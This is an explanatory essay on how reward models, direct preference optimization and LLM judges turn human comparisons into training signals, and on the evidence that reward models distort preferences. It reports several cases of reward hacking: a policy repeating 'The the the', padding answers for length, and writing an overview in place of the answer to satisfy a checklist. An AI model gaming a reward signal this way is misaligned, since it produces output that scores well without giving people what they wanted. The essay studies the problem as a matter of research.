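# Whether reward models distort human preferences, and whether LLM judges should replace them

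## How reward models, direct preference training and LLM judges work

A large language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text. It absorbs a lot of information from the enormous body of writing it is trained on, but does not reliably answer questions. For example, the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, farmers' rights over plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore train the model further, first by having it imitate good answers that people wrote, and then by using people's preferences between answers. They use preferences because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement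 Learning from Human Feedback*).

The standard way of using those preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use the human comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Critics think the reward model distorts the preferences it is trained on. Some of them would train the language model on the comparisons directly, mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO). Others would have a capable language model judge the answers.

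A single preference record can illustrate all three methods. Liu and colleagues take one from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. In the form that the training methods use, the record contains only the prompt, the two answers, and which one the person preferred. The person may have cared about the correct name, the caution, or just the fuller reply, but the record doesn't show which.

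### From comparisons to a score

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks an action. Here the action is an answer, and the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The reward model is usually a language model too. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the common design, in which a small linear layer attached to a language model converts the model's internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number for the prompt and answer together.

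No labeler ever supplied such a number, so the developers need an assumption that ties numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry on paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference in score into that probability. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, rising to 88% for 2 points and 95% for 3.

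This assumption about people could be false. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each gap in score is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model must predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time, even if they don't when they compare the two directly.

Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, the loss is

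$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives GPT-4's answer an invented score of 1.5 and Flan-T5's answer 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, so the wrongly ordered pair would change them more. If 100 people had judged this one pair and 73 had picked GPT-4's answer, the loss on those 100 records would be lowest at a gap of exactly 1. With a single record, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the gap is limited because the same weights also have to fit all the other pairs. This makes overfitting a practical worry, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data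 only once.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to both scores, to give 101.5 and 100.5, still means a 73% preference. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. So if an answer to the South African question and an answer to a request for a poem both score 1.5, that does not mean they are equally good. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this does not harm the usual training procedure, because two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy. The comparisons do constrain the size of the gap between scores, since doubling every gap turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

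*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic example of training with a reward model, OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, yielding 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward-model dataset held 33,000 training prompts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

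The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and every labeler followed the same Bradley–Terry probability, they would need to choose the higher-scoring response about 84% of the time to agree that often, which corresponds to a score gap of roughly 1.6. Real pairs vary a lot in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gaps in ordinary preference data are around one or two units rather than ten.

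### Reinforcement learning against the score

Once the reward model is fixed, the policy starts producing its own answers. It might now answer the South African question with Ramaphosa's name and no warning. The reward model can score that answer even though no labeler ever compared it with another. A reward model is practical because it turns a limited set of human comparisons into a training signal for any number of new answers. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

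The goal of this stage is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. On its own, it would favour putting all the probability on whichever answer scores highest. The second term, the KL penalty, compares the policy with the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage began. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly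 the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for runs with larger, 70-billion-parameter reward models, which did better with a lighter penalty. If the policy has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ is $0.05 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.23 units of score, well under the gap of 1 in the example. At the exact optimum of the objective, a score advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and nearly 500 million for $\beta = 0.05$.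 A finite training run may end far from the optimum, and reward models differ in how widely their scores spread, so no value of $\beta$ is strict or lax in itself. Still, at coefficients like these, a clear difference in score can lead the policy to favor an answer that was very unlikely under the reference model, even when the score is wrong.

The most common algorithm for this maximisation is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be in memory together: policy, reference, reward and value. Much of the appeal of the alternatives is that they need fewer models.

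### Training on the pairs directly

DPO trains the policy on the stored pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Its loss is the reward-model loss above with the score replaced by an implicit reward, $\beta \log\big[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. Rafailov and colleagues derive this substitution from the KL-penalised objective.

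For the South African pair, the policy and the reference model start out the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, in favour of GPT-4's to bring the prediction to 73%. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, an average increase of 25% on each of 45 tokens is enough. The policy can also shift the odds by making "Jacob Zuma" less likely.

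DPO removes the separate reward model and the sampling of new answers during training, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Liu and colleagues stress that DPO still relies on a single hidden score for each answer and on the same link between score differences and choices.

### Asking a language model

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied LLM judges as a cheap way to rank chatbots, and their prompt became a template for many others. The prompt instructs the model to judge two answers to a user's question impartially, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must not let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the result. It must give a short explanation first, then a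 verdict in a fixed code, with A or B for the better answer and C for a tie. The question and the two answers follow these instructions, with markers around each. For the South African pair, the output might be two sentences about who holds the office, followed by the code for GPT-4's answer.

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers and asks which is better. In pointwise judging, it contains one answer and asks for a grade, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten answers make 45 pairs but need only ten grades. They also note that grades may miss small differences that a side-by-side reading would catch, and are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference solution. This helps with mathematics problems, where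 a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a judge that could have solved the problem alone.

The probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible verdicts give a finer signal than a written verdict. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, label the two candidates 1 and 2, end the prompt where the verdict should come, and read the judge's probability for each digit. A result of 0.6 against 0.4 then records a mild preference. They ask the judge to reason in writing first, run each pair in both orders, and average the results. For pointwise grades, they average the possible grades, weighted by probability. If the judge puts probability 0.2 on a grade of 7, 0.5 on 8 and 0.3 on 9, the score is 8.1, which they then rescale to lie between −1 and 1.

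A number like that can replace $r(x,y)$ in the objective above, which removes the need for a reward model. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The policy answers the South African question, the judge grades the answer, and training uses that grade directly to update the policy. Pairwise verdicts are harder to use this way because they require a second answer for comparison. They are the natural input for fitting a reward model or running DPO.

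Researchers use the term "generative reward model" inconsistently. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, apply it to any language model that expresses its preference as text, whether or not it had special training. Lambert treats it as another name for an LLM judge. The term is more useful if it refers only to a model that developers have trained on preference data to write out its verdict. An off-the-shelf judge has not been trained to judge, so its standard comes from its general training and the prompt. A generative reward model has been fitted to somebody's recorded choices and differs from a scalar reward model only in the form of its output.

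### Three choices that often travel together

The choice between RLHF and DPO, or between reward models and LLM judges, involves three decisions, though arguments about these methods tend to treat each one as a single decision. The first is whether people or a model will supply the preferences. The second is whether to train the policy on those preferences through a scalar reward model, a loss on pairs, or a judge's verdicts. The third is whether to assess new answers from the policy while it trains or rely on a fixed set of old answers.

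The literature does not always distinguish between using an LLM judge to replace the reward model and using one to label the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues define RLAIF as RLHF with an LLM judge in place of the trained reward model. Their own account of Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that introduced RLAIF, does not fit this definition, because the AI feedback replaced some of the human labelers and Anthropic still trained a reward model. A language model read two answers along with one of about 16 written principles and picked the less harmful answer, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Anthropic trained a preference model, another name for a reward model, on both sets of comparisons and then used PPO to maximise its score.

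The main procedure of Lee and colleagues follows the same steps. They use a large judge, PaLM 2 L, to label the pairs, then train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, to reproduce those labels as a scalar score. The labels are soft values, such as 0.6 and 0.4, and don't just record the winner. Reinforcement learning then runs against the small model. They note that this amounts to distillation, which means copying a large model's behaviour into a small one. Every objection to compressing preferences into a scalar score also applies here, though the preferences are the judge's rather than people's.

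DPO also works the same way wherever its labels come from. Developers can collect answers from several models, have an LLM judge grade them, store a better and a worse answer as a pair, and train with the same loss. Lambert names UltraFeedback as the first prominent dataset of synthetic preferences and says that Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024, built on its method. He thinks most practitioners should start with direct training on synthetic preferences. Some recent datasets don't use a judge at all. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, so each answer's label is determined by which model wrote it.

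| Procedure | Who supplies the preference | What carries it to the policy | Fresh answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | Scalar reward model | Yes, scored by the reward model |
| Constitutional AI | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | Scalar reward model | Yes, scored by the reward model |
| RLAIF, main form | LLM judge | Scalar reward model | Yes, scored by the reward model |
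| Direct RLAIF | LLM judge | The judge's grade | Yes, graded by the judge |
| DPO, original form | People | Loss on pairs | No |
| DPO on judge-labelled pairs | LLM judge | Loss on pairs | No |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The policy itself, acting as judge | Loss on pairs | Yes, between rounds |

As the table shows, comparisons between methods are hard to interpret because the methods differ in more than one way. InstructGPT's recipe and original DPO differ in whether they use a reward model and in whether they train on newly generated answers. InstructGPT's recipe and direct RLAIF differ in whether they use a reward model and in where the preferences come from. If one method does better in either comparison, the reward model may or may not be the reason.

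The last column also doesn't show a difference of degree. Ordinary RLHF scores new answers with a reward model trained on human judgments of an earlier model's answers. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and Lee and colleagues call the result a stale reward model. A judge that needs no fitting to a particular set of answers avoids this kind of staleness, though it may still judge unfamiliar answers poorly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that developers can also gather new comparisons on the current best policy and use them to train a new reward model and then a new policy, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

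DPO can also run in rounds. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* describes a method in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and grades them itself from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a preference pair. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the improved model writes and grades the next batch.

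## The argument against reward models and four meanings of "distort"

The full argument for removing the reward model has four premises:

1. A reward model's scores depart systematically from people's preferences.
2. Training turns those departures into behaviour.
3. The departures come from the reward model, and not from the data, the raters or the optimiser (the algorithm that trains the policy to score well).
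4. Training directly on comparisons, or asking an instruction-tuned judge, departs less from people's preferences, or departs in ways that developers can more easily see and correct.

If all four claims are true, developers should drop the reward model. Most critics defend only some of them. Someone can accept that reward models are inaccurate and that training makes this worse, and still use one because the alternatives are no better. If the raters' choices are themselves at fault, DPO will learn the same fault because it trains on the same choices.

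*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) separates two assumptions behind RLHF. The first is that a score for each answer can stand in for preferences between pairs of answers. The second is that a reward model fitted to one set of answers will generalise to the different answers that the policy writes. DPO avoids only the second assumption, so a critic who objects to scoring answers at all has no reason to prefer it.

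### Distortion and faithful learning

Suppose raters compare answers to household questions, such as how to descale a kettle, and want detail. In 90% of the pairs, the longer answer is also the more detailed one. The raters pick the more detailed answer 80% of the time and hastily pick the other one the rest of the time. A reward model that has learned to score detail will match 80% of their choices. One that has learned to score length will match 74%, because it matches 80% of choices when the longer answer is more detailed and only 20% when it isn't.

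A gap of six points is easy to overlook, but a policy trained to maximize the length score learns to pad its answers. The reward model has then distorted what the raters wanted. The policy's answer about the kettle, for example, may run to 400 words without saying how much vinegar to use.

Now suppose the raters like long answers and pick the longer one 80% of the time. The same reward model agrees with 80% of their choices, and the policy learns the same padding, but this time the reward model has learned their preference faithfully. A developer who dislikes the padding needs to change the raters or their instructions. Switching to DPO wouldn't help, because the choices themselves favour length.

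A researcher needs pairs in which length and detail conflict to tell the two cases apart, such as a short answer with quantities and times against a long, vague one. If the original dataset had contained no such pairs, the records would have fitted both explanations equally well, and DPO could also have learned the wrong one. The reward model is most clearly at fault when the records separated length from detail and the model still learned to favor length.

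The right correction also depends on which case it is. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, combines a reward model's score with a penalty proportional to length. This penalty can help if raters wanted detail, although it also discourages detail, since detail takes words. If raters wanted length itself, the penalty overrides their preference. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) makes this distinction by defining a bias as an attribute of a text that people find undesirable but the reward model prefers.

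### Four meanings and a test for each

The padded kettle answer came from a reward model that had learned the wrong feature. To test for this, researchers can change one feature while holding the others fixed, for example by adding filler to an answer. If the score rises but raters don't like the answer any better, the model is rewarding something they don't want.

"Distort" can also mean merging many people into one score. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer brief answers and 40 always prefer long ones. A score that puts brief answers slightly ahead can predict the 60–40 split exactly, yet it ranks the answers wrongly for the other 40 raters every time. This error isn't visible in the average, so detecting it requires comparing the scores with each person's or each group's choices separately. Social-choice theorists measure the resulting loss with a distortion ratio, which is the worst-case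 ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers.

Other critics use "distort" to mean that the reward model keeps values from its base model, the language model that developers adapted to produce scores. Preference training may leave some of the base model's associations in place. Researchers can test this by training reward models built on different base models with the same comparisons. If the models built on one base consistently give higher scores to, say, cautious answers, the difference can't come from the raters, because every model learned from the same raters.

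Finally, optimisation can magnify small errors. A reward model may be right about nearly all the answers that raters saw and badly wrong about a few strange ones. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so the policy tends to find the strange ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) defines over-optimisation as a rise in the learned score while true quality levels off or falls. The test is to train a policy and have people judge its answers at intervals during training, without seeing the scores.

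Benchmarking a finished reward model can miss this last problem. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for building preference datasets, found that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did better than the paper's LLM judge on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. But models fine-tuned on data labelled with the reward model's scores became significantly worse, so the paper used the judge instead. This result comes from early experiments, so it is weak evidence against reward models in general, but it is a good reason to distrust benchmark accuracy. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately care about the policy.

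### What counts as the true preference

All of these tests compare the scores with what people prefer, which can be defined in more than one way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the common assumption that people's choices arise from a ground-truth reward function that nobody can observe. In practice, researchers have to use something else as the standard, such as the rater's click, the judgement the rater would reach after careful thought, or the rater's welfare.

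These can all differ. Suppose someone who is short of money asks about a payday loan and gets three answers. One is reassuring, one works out the full cost, and one recommends a free debt adviser. The person clicks on the reassuring answer within seconds. With ten minutes and a calculator, they would have picked the answer that works out the full cost. The debt adviser might leave them best off, but they are too embarrassed to ever choose that answer.

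A reward model that ranks the reassuring answer first is right if the standard is the rater's click, but wrong if it is the rater's considered judgement or welfare. An LLM judge that favours the cost calculation would look inaccurate when compared with the click, even though the rater would agree with it on reflection. Developers can record clicks easily, while considered judgements take more time and may require raters to check facts. If welfare is the standard, somebody has to decide what is good for the rater, possibly against the rater's own wishes.

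The loss function that trains a reward model uses only the clicks, so a reward model that critics say teaches flattery may be reproducing clicks on flattering answers. In one forum exchange about RLHF, a participant argued that most of the practical difficulty is getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale. If so, removing the reward model would leave most of the problem unsolved.

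### Who makes the argument

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made one of the best-known criticisms of reward models, calling the reward model "just a vibe check" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. In the full post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines using RLHF to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People would choose which of two board positions they liked better, perhaps 100,000 times, and the program would train against a reward model fitted to their choices.

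Karpathy thinks this would fail for two reasons. First, people may like positions that don't lead to a win. Second, and much worse in his view, training would soon find bad positions that happen to get very high scores because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. He says the same happens with language models, such as when an assistant starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly.

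His complaint about misleading preferences would apply even to a perfect model of the raters, because he compares the score with whether the problem was solved correctly. Only his complaint about abnormally high scores concerns a fault in the reward model itself. He calls RLHF a net helpful step, but he wants an objective reward instead, like winning a game. He does not propose DPO or an LLM judge as a replacement.

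Forum arguments also tend to be narrower than the full case. In a discussion of DPO, one participant welcomed it for removing the risk that a reward model is too weak to capture the patterns in people's preferences. Another suspected that reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what people wanted, had merely become implicit. The remark that a reward model adds a step of indirection comes from a separate discussion, about whether preference training encourages models to seek power. The person who made it seems to have thought that the indirection made power-seeking less likely, so it wasn't an argument for removing the reward model.

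In *RLLM*, work that also appears in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta argue for replacing scalar reward models with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. They say a scalar reward model gives a number without reasoning first, and they think this makes it prone to reward hacking, poor at judging unfamiliar answers and mostly ineffective for improving reasoning.

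However, the judge they recommend as a replacement has special training. They trained Qwen3-32B on 18,774 examples built from the policy's own answers to hard mathematics and science problems. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, had marked those answers correct or incorrect. The trained judge produced better policies than judges they had only prompted, including GPT-OSS-120B. The main training labels recorded correctness, so this result supports using a reasoning judge for problems with right answers, but doesn't show that such a judge matches people's preferences more closely.

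*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues that a reward model's standard for a good answer can be arbitrary. The proposed method turns each instruction into a checklist of yes/no requirements, such as whether the text contains three commas. A 72-billion-parameter judge grades an answer on each requirement, with help from a program where code can check it. In the experiment, several graders each chose the better answers for DPO training of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The graders included two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same judge without a checklist. The table gives average scores on two tests of following detailed instructions.

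| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The checklist method did best on both tests, although Skywork beat it by a large margin on AlpacaEval, which measures more general helpfulness. Without the checklist, the judge did worse than both reward models and made the policy worse than it was before training. But in early runs with checklists, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a general requirement to every checklist to discourage this.

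A judge can also look more faithful than it is because its verdicts are consistent. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as biased but low in noise. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether the content of a summary could be attributed to its source article. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but a dedicated model trained on human ratings matched people's ratings better than the language models did. Collecting more labels from the same judge repeats its bias, although averaging labels from different people can reduce noise.

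### The audit argument for keeping reward models

Lambert defends reward models on the grounds that people can inspect them. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an essay from early 2024 in his newsletter Interconnects, he points out that an auditor can write two answers that differ only in, say, the political view they express, and see which scores higher. The auditor doesn't have to write a judging prompt, and the model doesn't have to generate a long explanation. An auditor could also examine the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO, but that is more tedious and requires the reference model as well.

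He also thinks a separate reward model helps accountability, because it lets people see that training pursues "a specific notion of reward", which may differ from human preferences. He values the fine gradations of a scalar score and worries that DPO and generative judges lose them.

An audit can reveal strange behaviour without explaining it. Lambert ran an off-the-shelf reward model on a sentence, adding one piece at a time. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31. Adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.20, and adding "do you" raised it to 2.38. He couldn't say why. Reward models usually learn from complete answers, not fragments like these, so the swings may not matter much for finished answers. But he notes that incomplete answers in PPO training also get wildly varying rewards.

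Researchers can also look inside the model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* tries this on a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The method found features that raise or lower the score, but it didn't account for all the differences in reward. The paper also tries to use the features to write prompts that would trick the model, which failed for a few features, such as those for famous names and films.

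None of this helps people who can't get hold of the model. Lambert complained in the 2024 essay that the top laboratories had released no reward models, and he argues for access in *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*. He also says developers tend to treat the reward model as a by-product of training, in which case they may never audit it themselves.

Lambert expects generative reward models to match or surpass scalar ones in the long term. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says they are already more interpretable, because they write critiques and reasoning that people can read. But *Style over Substance* (2024) warns that LLM judges have implicit biases that can affect their verdicts whatever their instructions. A developer can't find these biases by reading the judge's prompt, and has to test the judge on controlled pairs, as Lambert proposes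 for reward models. Changing the prompt's wording may also change the results.

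## What reward models learn besides the preferences

Researchers can test the first and third premises on a finished reward model before anyone trains a policy with it. To establish the first, they need to find scores that differ systematically from people's choices. The third is harder to establish because a wrong score can also come from bad labels or the base model.

### When the score and the rater disagree

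The simplest check is to run a reward model over the comparisons it was trained on and count how often it scores the rejected answer higher. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this with hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs in which people picked the more helpful or less harmful reply. It used two 435-million-parameter reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets and the later one on those three plus hh-rlhf, so the difference between them shows what the later model learned from hh-rlhf.

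The later model gave the person's choice the higher score in 74% of pairs, compared with 57% for the earlier one. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". This is about 41,800 pairs, made up of the 18% that both reward models got wrong and the 8% that only the later one got wrong. Their results give the 26% as a share of the whole dataset, although their abstract reads as if it applied only where a language model also disagreed with the human labels.

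Even a perfect model of the raters would disagree with some of their recorded choices. If hh-rlhf's raters were about as consistent as InstructGPT's, a model that always picked the answer raters were more likely to choose would still disagree with about 16% of the recorded choices. The 26% disagreement rate is therefore an upper limit on the reward model's error rate, and probably well above the true figure.

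To find out what the scores depend on, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each conversation for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted this regression:

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

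Here $t_i$ is one of the two conversations in pair $i$, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if it has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two conversations share, which is most of their text, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature imprint, the number of points a feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

Training on hh-rlhf raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.09 predicts that people choose the harmless answer 89% of the time. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, which still predicts a 69% preference for the eloquent answer. Both changes are in the direction a developer would want, but an imprint shows only what the score depends on. If raters also like eloquent answers, 0.81 could accurately reflect their taste. Running the same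 regression on the raters' choices would test this.

GPT-4 Turbo's marks also imply a preference whenever it marked only one of the two answers as helpful or harmless. It had no preference on 73% of the pairs. On the rest, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both reward models did, but only 34% of the time when both reward models disagreed with the label. It therefore sided with the reward models in about two thirds of those disagreements.

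One explanation is that many of these labels are bad. Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs and found that the two answers were often indistinguishable, so a rater's pick may be close to random. Resistance was also more common when the rejected answer had good features or the chosen one had bad ones, such as sexually explicit content. The other explanation is that language models share tastes that people don't have. Both models learned from large amounts of existing text before preference training, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the labels are bad. Revel and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity, and some of the marks changed when they used a different language model. New human raters would have to judge the disputed pairs to settle the question.

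For a rough estimate, suppose GPT-4 Turbo is always right when it picks a response, and the pairs where it picks neither would split the same way. Then the reward model is wrong on about 10% of the dataset, and the labels are wrong on another 16%. If GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the reward model only because both favor the same kinds of response, the reward model is wrong on more than 10%.

Noise in the labels is unlikely to explain all of reward models' errors. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same dataset, and none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When they added four simple signals (length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt), the best result rose to 0.84. Mostly random labels wouldn't have allowed such an improvement,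 so ordinary reward-model training seems to have missed some of what the raters cared about.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Most of the answers a policy could write never appear in any dataset. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten high-ranking open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in the models' vocabularies. A model built on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

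Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and "blacks" was also close to the bottom. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, but it also scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below nearly every piece of broken code in the vocabulary.

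Christian and colleagues think this probably comes from the training data, where such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers. The raters may have rejected abuse, and the reward model may have learned to give low scores to the name of the group being abused. If few of the records mention these groups in a harmless way, a reward model can't learn from them whether the raters objected to the abuse or to the name. The kettle example had the same problem with length and detail.

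The models also tended to give common words higher scores. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then held in two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, five when it asked for the greatest, and eight when it asked for the worst. This bias has no obvious connection to what raters want, but one would expect it to remain from a language model's original training to predict text.

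All of these scores are extrapolations, since raters compare full answers and have probably never compared "freedom" with "love" as one-word replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a reward model misrepresents the choices it learned from, but better evidence of how it will score unfamiliar answers.

### Values from the base model

The two models from one developer had the same preference data, so something other than the raters must explain why they differed on "love" and "freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the difference to the base models. They compared how the same ten reward models ranked 263 words across 54 prompts. Psychologists had classed each word as either agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, as in "friends" and "love").

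The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. For prompts about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama model, they included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so the Llama models also favoured communion, but less strongly.

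The same difference was already present in the plain language models, before anybody had made reward models from them. Christian and colleagues measured it by treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that had gone through preference training, and working out which reward would have produced the change. The result is an implicit reward like DPO's, which they weighted so that words neither model would ever say didn't dominate:

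$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is a word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token the two models share, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. They repeated this for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models that they could make from sizes between 1 and 70 billion parameters, 21 in all, and "Freedom" beat "Love" in each one.

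The ten public reward models differed in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained matched models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons in the same way and saved a copy of each every 1,000 steps. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons compiled by the company Skywork. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

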